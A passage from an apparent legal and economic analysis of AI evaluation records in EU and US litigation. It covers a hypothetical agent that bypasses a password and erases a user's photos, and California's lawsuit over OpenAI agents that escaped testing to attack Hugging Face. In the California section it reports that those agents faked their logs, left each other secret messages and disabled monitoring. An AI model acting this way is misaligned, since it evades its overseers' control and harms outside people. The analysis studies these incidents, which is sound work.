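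Members of the public can request documents under a separate EU law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A researcher could argue that people near a possible target need to know about a dangerous model, but EU courts have usually protected the files of open competition cases.

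A plaintiff in the United States could ask Larkfield directly for its copy of the model report. US courts do not treat EU confidentiality as a privilege, though they may defer to a foreign regulator's objections. In *In re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (2007), a federal judge in California refused to make a company produce its correspondence with the Commission about a cartel, partly because the Commission objected. The same reasoning might help Larkfield withhold a report it wrote for the AI Office, but not test transcripts it would have kept anyway.

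### Self-incrimination and lawyers' advice

The AI Act doesn't define how far a company must help the Commission prove a case against it. The best guide is competition law, where the Commission has been demanding companies' documents for decades.

#### *Orkem*

*Orkem v. Commission* (1989) began with an investigation into possible price-fixing in the thermoplastics industry. The Commission ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about meetings between producers and about what they had done to support prices. Orkem argued that it had a right not to incriminate itself.

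The Court of Justice partly agreed with Orkem. A company must supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not make it give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because proving that is the Commission's job. Orkem therefore had to say who attended the meetings and when they took place, but did not have to answer questions that assumed the producers had agreed on prices or quotas.

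This limit should carry over to the AI Act, because the Court based it on a company's right to defend itself, which matters just as much when the fine concerns AI. The Commission could therefore ask Larkfield how many attacks succeeded, who rejected the identity checks and when, but not why its safeguards failed to meet Article 55.

A mandatory incident report is harder, because the developer has to describe what went wrong and may know that the description suggests a breach. Larkfield could reasonably describe what the model did and which safeguard it got past, and leave the Commission to decide whether there was a breach.

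Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the Court held that an individual facing punitive sanctions for insider dealing could refuse to give answers that might establish his guilt. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers, so an engineer at Larkfield would rarely need this right unless another law exposed her personally to such sanctions.

#### *Akzo Nobel*

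In 2003, Commission officials searched the offices of Akzo Nobel and a subsidiary in Manchester. They copied two emails between the subsidiary's general manager and an in-house competition lawyer, who was a member of the Dutch bar. Akzo claimed the emails were privileged.

The Court of Justice rejected a claim of privilege for in-house lawyers' advice in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v. Commission* (2010). It held that an employed lawyer depends on the company financially and so cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer, whatever professional rules apply. Critics answer that in-house lawyers are the ones who can stop a bad decision early, and that managers will consult them less if regulators can read the advice. The critics' argument has some force at an AI company, where a lawyer may have only days to comment on a release. But the company can still get protected advice from an outside lawyer.

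Under *AM & S Europe v. Commission* (1982), the protection covers only communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. A memo from Larkfield's law firm in San Francisco could therefore be unprotected in Brussels even if it is privileged in California.

*Akzo* will probably apply under the AI Act as well, since the Act contains no privilege rule and the Commission enforces both the Act and competition law. A court could still decide that its reasoning applies only to competition cases. In *Ordre des avocats du barreau de Luxembourg* (2024), a tax case, the Court gave strong protection to legal advice in every field, but the advice came from an outside law firm.

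The conflict could hurt OpenAI and Anthropic in US lawsuits. If either company included legal advice in the documents it gave the AI Office before the formal requests, a plaintiff could argue that the company had shared the advice voluntarily and so waived its privilege.

### Disclosure in a claim for a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so European courts will not have to decide whether an AI system qualifies, a question disputed in the United States. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

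Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. The business whose network a hacker attacked with Larkfield's model would have to rely on other national laws.

#### A claim from Madrid

Suppose Larkfield releases a new AI agent in Spain in March 2027. Marta, a teacher, asks it to clear space on her home computer. She leaves the agent running, and it gets past the password on a backup drive and erases 12 years of family photographs. A recovery firm restores most of them for €4,000. If Marta had kept copies of the photographs online for free, she might have no financial loss to claim.

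Marta sues Larkfield in Madrid and asks for its tests of whether the agent deletes files or gets around passwords. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The agent's activity log and the recovery firm's report should be enough. The directive gives her no right to evidence before she sues, but it doesn't change any national rules on getting evidence that early.

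The judge may order only what is necessary and proportionate. Larkfield's tests on deleting files clearly qualify, and so do the transcripts of the simulated network attack if they show the model getting past passwords. Larkfield's biological tests don't qualify. Larkfield may object that the transcripts contain trade secrets, but the judge can restrict who reads them instead of refusing the request. The judge can also make Larkfield present the evidence in a form Marta can understand, which could mean adding a short explanation of the scores to the thousands of pages of logs.

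If Larkfield complies, Marta still has to prove that the agent was defective. The transcripts may help her, and an expert could explain that an agent should ask before it bypasses a password. Even then, the technology might be too complex for her to prove exactly what went wrong. Article 10 lets the judge presume a defect, a causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely.

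If Larkfield refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the judge must presume that the agent was defective, and Marta does not have to show bad faith. The judge must then presume that the defect caused her loss if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Erased files would be consistent with an agent that ignores access controls. Larkfield can rebut both presumptions, but it would have to explain why the judge should trust its other evidence while it withholds the tests.

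Under Rule 37(b), US judges can similarly treat a fact as proven when a party disobeys a discovery order, but they can also choose a milder response. The European presumption is mandatory, which makes refusing to disclose evidence riskier. But it applies only to evidence that the company has, so Marta gets no presumption if Larkfield never tested whether its agent deletes files.

Larkfield might also argue that when it released the agent, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Member states can remove this defence, but where it exists, the company has to prove it. An internal transcript of the same behaviour would defeat the argument.

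#### If a hacker erased the photographs

Marta would have a much weaker case if a hacker had used Larkfield's model to break into her computer. Larkfield would compare its model to a kitchen knife, which is not defective just because a criminal can use it. Marta would answer that Larkfield runs its model on its own servers and could have checked who was using it. If she proved a defect, the hacker's involvement would not reduce Larkfield's liability to her under the directive. But she would find it hard to convince the judge that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse a hacker's request.

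#### Getting the documents in California

Marta may be able to get evidence through a US court instead of relying on the Spanish one. A US statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets federal judges order a person or company in their district to produce material for a foreign case. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that AMD could use the statute to seek Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission, although the judge did not have to grant the request. A judge in California could order Larkfield to give Marta its test transcripts under American discovery rules. Larkfield would argue that she was trying to avoid Spain's limits on disclosure, and judges take that into account.

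### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a separate law for claims that depend on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the injured person sued. If a company disobeyed, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault caused what the AI system did.

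The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were enough and that a third law would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave companies and victims with different rules in each country.

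The dispute resumed after the break-ins of summer 2026. The four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, said the withdrawal had left gaps in the law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it is unclear who is ultimately responsible when a model that a company has sold hacks a website.

They are right that the gap exists. A business that loses money because an AI agent broke into its network must usually prove fault under national law, often without access to the developer's tests. But the withdrawn proposal would have closed less of that gap than they imply. Its disclosure rule covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and a general-purpose model would not usually have counted as one. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI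 in a 2024 study for the European Parliament. Without that change, the business would probably have had no better claim to Larkfield's evaluation report than it has now.

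## California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The test records are therefore evidence of a real break-in as well as of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI has said publicly that its agents carried out the attack. California's claims that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, misled the public and broke the law are still allegations.

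### From the attack to the lawsuit

Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). California says the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July. It did so before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

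In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, MLex (2026) reported. OpenAI published a technical report later that month. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of an outside investigation on 26 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

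Bonta then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, probably on 30 September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts it in September, but IBTimes UK puts it in October. Bonta's office posted its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), late on 30 September and edited it the next morning. The office wrote that Bonta had served the subpoena "yesterday" and announced the investigation "last month". He announced the investigation in September, so the office must have written this for release on 1 October, which would make "yesterday" 30 September.

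Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the summons. OpenAI could file a demurrer, the state's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, which would test whether the allegations, if true, amount to a legal claim.

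### Unfair competition

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The office says the company actually removed its models' usual safeguards during tests, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

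Removing the safeguards is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because a tester measuring how well a model can hack has to stop it from refusing. The state's argument about monitoring is stronger. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If OpenAI was promising the public constant oversight at the time, a judge could well find the promise misleading.

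OpenAI might answer that it was describing its research rather than advertising a product, so the First Amendment fully protects what it said. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had issued press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that these were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable under the Unfair Competition Law if they were false or misleading. OpenAI's assurances about its model testing are much like the ones Nike gave about those factories.

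A hacking offence would be harder to prove. California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to people who knowingly access a system without permission. OpenAI told its agents to hack a test environment, but nobody has shown that anyone at the company wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The state can show that a practice was unfair or likely to deceive the public without proving that kind of intent.

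### Public nuisance

California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state says unsafe tests could hurt companies, government bodies and people online more than they benefit society. The complaint lists attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on foreign government databases holding health information. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

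A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can point out that Hugging Face is one company. Much of the state's argument concerns harm that has not happened, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals. The other incidents California lists help its case, because repeated break-ins make the risk to the public look less speculative. California also avoids the lack-of-control problem that defeated Oklahoma's opioid case, because OpenAI ran these agents on its own systems and could have switched them off.

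Testing a model's hacking skills before release is useful to the public, as OpenAI will surely stress. But the state objects only to testing without adequate containment and monitoring, so a judge weighing the harm against the social value should probably compare what those precautions would have cost with the harm they would have prevented.

### What California wants

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could regulate OpenAI's testing more closely than SB 53 does, because the Act lets developers write their own frameworks.

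The state also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint's title mentions only penalties and equitable relief (court orders rather than compensation), although NPR writes that California is seeking monetary damages. Hugging Face would have to bring its own case for damages.

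The penalties might be small. At $2,500 per defendant for each violation, they would total $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents and held both named defendants liable for all of them. That is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached the public, as a court did with Johnson & Johnson's marketing. Disgorgement could also be expensive, but the state would have to identify profits that OpenAI made from testing unreleased models.

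### Whether the case depends on SB 53

California is not bringing a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, and the opening pages do not mention SB 53. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, or ask the court for permission to add an SB 53 claim if discovery revealed grounds for one.

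Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which would violate the law if those policies were part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which could breach SB 53's whistleblower rules if the law protects those employees.

The state can also use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge misleading statements that SB 53's narrower ban would not cover, including reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

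### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was probably right about the three kinds of critical safety incident that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) describes a slightly wider definition in the Act's whistleblower section. That definition also covers property damage, but only where someone has tampered with or gained access to a model's weights.

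The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. KQED and the Assembly's background paper both omit it when they describe the law. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector* explains that the Act excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED writes that it does.

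Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its report. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors it, so this finding weakens OpenAI's argument that its agents got past a control without deceiving anyone.

The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California could argue that about 700 agents had jointly attacked an outside company while hiding their actions, and that a similar attack on a hospital network could kill people. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for test answers and caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack was arguably reportable on the evidence available by late August, but a court that reads penalty laws narrowly might well disagree.

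A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show that this increased catastrophic risk.

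State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That seems plausible, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, or its controls failed badly, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement did not depend on deception, but OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

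### The dispute over 80 incidents

California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, puts the number of public disclosures at 27, citing the complaint. Neither NPR nor the Associated Press gives that figure, so it warrants some caution.

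Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to one breaking into a government database. The number is also hard to judge without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

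California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about all the incidents the company knows of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. No court has decided whether OpenAI's answers were inadequate.

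Representative Greg Casar made a similar complaint in a letter that his office released. He told OpenAI that its reply of 31 August was "insufficient" because it had not provided the logs he had asked for. The company had referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation, technical reports and the work of METR and Redwood. Casar's letter did not legally require OpenAI to answer, as a valid subpoena would.

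OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour. He cited the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against OpenAI's instructions or goals. OpenAI has published more about this attack than SB 53 clearly required. But METR and Redwood examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how OpenAI had responded, which are among the most important subjects in the state's case.

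Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. In CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its AI systems.

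Showing that competitors did the same thing does not usually defeat an enforcement suit, but it could help OpenAI argue that even careful developers have these failures. Comparing 80 with three would be unfair, since the companies may have counted different things. California would do better to compare the companies' precautions and how quickly each noticed a problem. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

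### What happens to the documents

California has sued, so it can get documents through discovery as well as its investigative power. A judge will probably decide the case without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the government sues under the Unfair Competition Law for penalties and an injunction. OpenAI therefore has less reason to argue that alarming test results would be unfairly prejudicial.

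#### The published reports

California can use OpenAI's published reports against the company at trial, because section 1222 of California's Evidence Code allows the use of statements that a party authorised. The state does not have to compel OpenAI to produce these reports, since they are already public. OpenAI can claim privilege over the legal advice behind them, but not over the published text.

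The METR and Redwood findings are hearsay if California offers them to prove what happened, unless OpenAI adopted them. OpenAI may not have adopted them by referring Casar to them, since a company can cite a report without agreeing with all of it. The state could ask the researchers to testify instead. Hiring an expert to repeat their conclusions would not work, because the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Sanchez* (2016), a criminal case, that experts may not present case-specific hearsay as fact.

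OpenAI's reports also describe the safeguards it added after the attack. Under section 1151, California cannot use these safeguards to prove that OpenAI was negligent or otherwise at fault. OpenAI may want the judge to hear about them, because they would help it argue that an injunction is no longer necessary.

#### The redacted letters

The subpoena was the first way to compel these communications. The state can now demand complete copies in discovery, where the communications need only be relevant to the subject matter of the case. OpenAI would have to justify its redactions, and SB 53's redaction rules would not help it because they cover documents the Act requires developers to publish. If OpenAI redacted details of a software flaw, a judge could order it to disclose them under a protective order.

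Attorney-client privilege does not easily cover messages that OpenAI sent to outsiders. Some of these may be notices to organisations whose systems its agents had accessed, since Pusateri said in the autumn that the company had notified those affected. A notice of a break-in is not confidential legal advice, even if a lawyer wrote it. California could use such a notice at trial as an authorised statement by OpenAI. It could also use the recipient's reply to show that OpenAI had received a warning, but would need a hearsay exception to use the reply as evidence that its contents were true.

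#### The unreleased incident records

The most valuable records are probably the logs and internal reviews of the 80 or so incidents. Before suing, California could have asked the superior court to enforce its subpoena for them under the *Morton Salt* test. In discovery, OpenAI might argue that records of tests unrelated to Hugging Face are irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. California has a good answer, because it alleges a continuing pattern of failures and needs records of the other incidents to prove it.

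The logs mostly record what the agents did, so hearsay is a small obstacle at trial. Authenticity is a bigger problem than usual because the agents faked parts of their logs. California could compare the logs with OpenAI's server records or subpoena Hugging Face's. A false entry could still be useful evidence if the state could show that an agent wrote it to hide something.

Original logs are not privileged, even if OpenAI later gave copies to its lawyers. A review that OpenAI's lawyers ordered to prepare for lawsuits might be protected work product, especially after 15 attorneys general told the company to keep its records. But OpenAI has described its broader review of model activity as part of its safety response, and it would have needed much of that work even if nobody had sued. The lawyers' written opinions would remain protected.

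Bonta's office has also asked anyone with information relevant to the case to contact it. An OpenAI employee who works on critical safety incidents could tell the attorney general about undisclosed ones, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation if her report met the Act's standard.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over a product that millions of people were already using. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored internal and external safety warnings, released a chatbot that encourages self-harm and violence, and assured users that it was safe (Fortune, 2026). By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbots.

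PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Next Web lists Florida's claims as four for unfair and deceptive practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. California makes only two claims and names no individuals, though it can add defendants later. It also does not have to argue about whether an AI model is a product.

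The two states would use safety evaluations differently. Florida would want results from before each release to show that OpenAI knew about a danger when it put ChatGPT on the market. It would also have to connect the chatbot to what a particular user did. The state cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In California's case, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so the company cannot blame a customer, and its records of the test are direct evidence of the harm.

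Florida also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, over the same shooting. Altman might therefore be able to refuse to answer some questions in the civil case on the ground that his answers could incriminate him, though OpenAI could not withhold its records for that reason.

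## How disclosure and liability change the incentive to test

A law that makes companies disclose test results can lead them to run fewer tests. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability has no findings to disclose and no record of them for a plaintiff to use in court. This risk is greatest where the law requires disclosure but leaves testing optional, and smaller where the law also requires testing or holds the developer liable for harm regardless of what it knew.

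### A model of testing and silence

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed firms that can pay to find out how risky their products are. In their model, buyers bear the harm and know how risk varies across products in general, but not how risky a particular product is or whether its maker has tested it.

In a simplified example, a product is worth $100 to each buyer and is equally likely to carry an expected harm of $0 or $40. Buyers pay $100 minus the harm they expect. The firm can run a test that reveals the true figure, at a cost of c per unit sold.

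If disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume the worst about a firm that publishes no result, an untested product sells for $60. A firm that tests has a 50% chance of a good result, which it publishes and charges $100. If the result is bad, the firm hides it and charges $60. Its average price is $80, or $20 more than without the test, so it tests if the cost of testing, c, is below $20.

Now suppose the law makes firms publish any results they have but doesn't make them test. If a firm publishes nothing, buyers learn only that it hasn't tested, so they expect the average harm of $20 and pay $80. A firm that tests gets $100 half the time and $60 the other half, which also averages $80. Testing doesn't raise the average price, so the firm won't pay for it.

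The full model gives a less extreme result. Under voluntary disclosure, firms with bad results can hide among silent firms that have no results, so buyers treat silence as only partly bad news. If half the firms in the example tested, buyers would expect a harm of about $27 from a silent firm's product, and a test would be worth about $13.

Testing is also still worth something to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because buyers differ in what they will pay and a firm that knows the harm can set a better price. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and has 100 potential buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Under the formula in Polinsky and Shavell's appendix, a test would raise the firm's expected profit from $1,600 to $1,700. Buyers would gain $50 in total, but the firm ignores their gain, so it would skip a $120 test even though the combined benefit is $150.

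Either rule can therefore be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything the firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to find out more. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. More testing isn't always worth its cost, either. A test benefits society when someone acts on the result, by avoiding the product or making it safer. In the first example, everyone buys the product whatever the result, so the firm's extra $20 is only a higher price that buyers pay.

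### How liability changes the result

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm its product causes. Buyers know they will get compensation, so they pay $100 whatever the risk and don't care whether the firm discloses its test results. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome.

The firm still has a reason to test, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew about it. Suppose a $30 safeguard would remove the $40 harm. An untested firm wouldn't buy the safeguard, since it expects to pay only $20 in damages. A firm that tested would buy it only when the harm was $40, which would cut its average cost from $20 to $15 and make the test worth $5. (This adds a step to the model, where firms choose their level of care before they learn the result.)

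In the model, a negligence rule leaves firms' incentives to test the same as with no liability, because firms take exactly the care that courts require and therefore never have to pay damages.

That conclusion depends on courts setting the standard of care without regard to the test. In practice, a bad result can raise the standard, as it did for the fictional Larkfield when its evaluation justified the cost of identity checks. A developer might avoid testing in the hope of a more lenient standard, but courts can remove that advantage by treating the failure to test as careless. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer has a duty to test its product and must know what an expert would know about the product's dangers. If courts applied that rule firmly to AI developers, ignorance of a danger would be a poor defence.

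### Requiring the test as well

In the model, a duty to test removes the problem because no firm can choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could control testing perfectly.

Regulators can't simply require the most important tests, because they don't know which ones those are. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

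AI evaluations leave even more room for this. A law could require Larkfield to test its model on a simulated network attack, and Larkfield could comply with a few runs and poor tools. The EU's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods would rule out some of that, though "state of the art" is harder to enforce than a fixed list of methods. SB 53 is looser still, because each developer chooses its own tests.

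### Where frontier AI differs from the model

The economic model fits a car or a medicine better than a frontier AI system, mainly because it assumes that buyers suffer the harm. If a hacker used Larkfield's AI to attack a hospital, the victims would be patients who had never bought anything from Larkfield. Its customers have little reason to pay less for an AI that might hurt strangers, and a security firm might pay more for one with a high hacking score. Disclosure then has to work through regulators, journalists and plaintiffs rather than prices. The economic model does fit cases where customers are harmed, such as when an AI agent deletes their files.

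Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a test reveals the exact harm and that the firm can prove the result. An AI evaluation score is less exact, and a company can try several test set-ups and publish the most flattering result. Buyers in the model know the odds of each level of harm, but nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe.

In the model, each firm's product has its own separate risk, but a trick that defeats one AI developer's safeguards often works on another's. A company that publishes a weakness therefore helps rivals that paid nothing for the test, which is another reason to expect too little testing.

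But the model leaves out other reasons developers have to test. They need to know what an AI system can do in order to train it, sell it and use it safely themselves. A disclosure law probably won't stop them measuring how well a system writes code. It is more likely to discourage optional tests with little commercial use, such as checking whether the system can help someone make a weapon.

### When liability is not enough

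*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. It identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers of frontier AI understand their models better than any agency does. This is an argument for liability over regulation, because the threat of damages lets developers choose their own precautions.

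Developers' limited ability to pay damages favours regulation over liability. Suppose a $200 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The precaution would spare society an expected $1 billion in harm. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the precaution would save the developer an expected $100 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. Insurance would help only if the insurer covered much more than the developer's own assets and charged less for safer models.

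Victims may also fail to sue, since they often can't trace an attack to a particular model. Even a rich developer will then bear too little of the harm. Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, but that advantage is smaller here than in most industries because an agency would have only a few frontier developers to supervise.

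*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) argues that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation. A regulator that lacks information will set some requirements at the wrong level, and liability gives companies a reason to go beyond them. On this view, a law should require a minimum amount of testing, and a company that met the minimum should still be liable for carelessness.

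### What companies have done in practice

The US chemical industry provides a near test of the model's prediction. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company planning to make a new chemical had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any safety data it had, but did not have to produce any. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that only about 15% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained health or safety test data. The disclosure rule may not have been the main reason for the lack of data, since tests are expensive and many new chemicals never reach the market. Still, the rule did not lead most companies to test. Pesticide makers, who had to test their products before selling them, submitted far more data.

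The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to report any information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but many didn't. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap the penalties of companies that came forward, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. With little enforcement, the disclosure duty had failed to bring out research the companies had already done.

Some companies have stopped research that might hurt them in court. In the early 1980s two scientists at Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed their laboratory in 1984, and DeNoble later told Congress that managers had worried about lawsuits. Documents about Meta's research on teenagers suggest a similar worry.

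Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law itself encourages manufacturers to avoid safety research. Victims have to prove that a product caused their illness, and a manufacturer that does the research may supply that proof. Her argument is persuasive for diseases that appear decades later, but weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a network, because the victim's own records may show what happened. These examples can't show how common it is to avoid research, since such decisions usually become public only when somebody sues or testifies.

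#### Aviation reports

Aviation, by contrast, protected people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who files within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation can't use it. NASA now receives around 100,000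 reports a year.

The programme's success supports a safe harbor, a rule that shields people or companies from some liability if they meet stated conditions. But there are too few frontier developers to hide the identity of one that reports, as NASA can with one pilot among hundreds of thousands. The programme also mainly protects individuals. An AI version might work better for engineers who report their own mistakes than for the companies that employ them.

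#### The EPA's audit policy

Under the EPA's audit policy, which dates from 1995, the agency can waive the part of a penalty that reflects how serious a violation was if the company found the violation through its own audit, reported it within 21 days and corrected it. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through monitoring that the law already required.

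In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found that companies mostly used the EPA's self-audit policy to report minor violations, such as paperwork failures. Companies may have hidden the serious ones, or audits may be better at finding missing forms. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or were watching them closely. Leniency for self-reporting therefore seems to work best where companies expect the regulator to find the violation anyway. California can inspect very little of what happens inside a frontier AI laboratory, so a safe harbor there might also attract mostly reports of minor violations.

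#### Silence from AI developers

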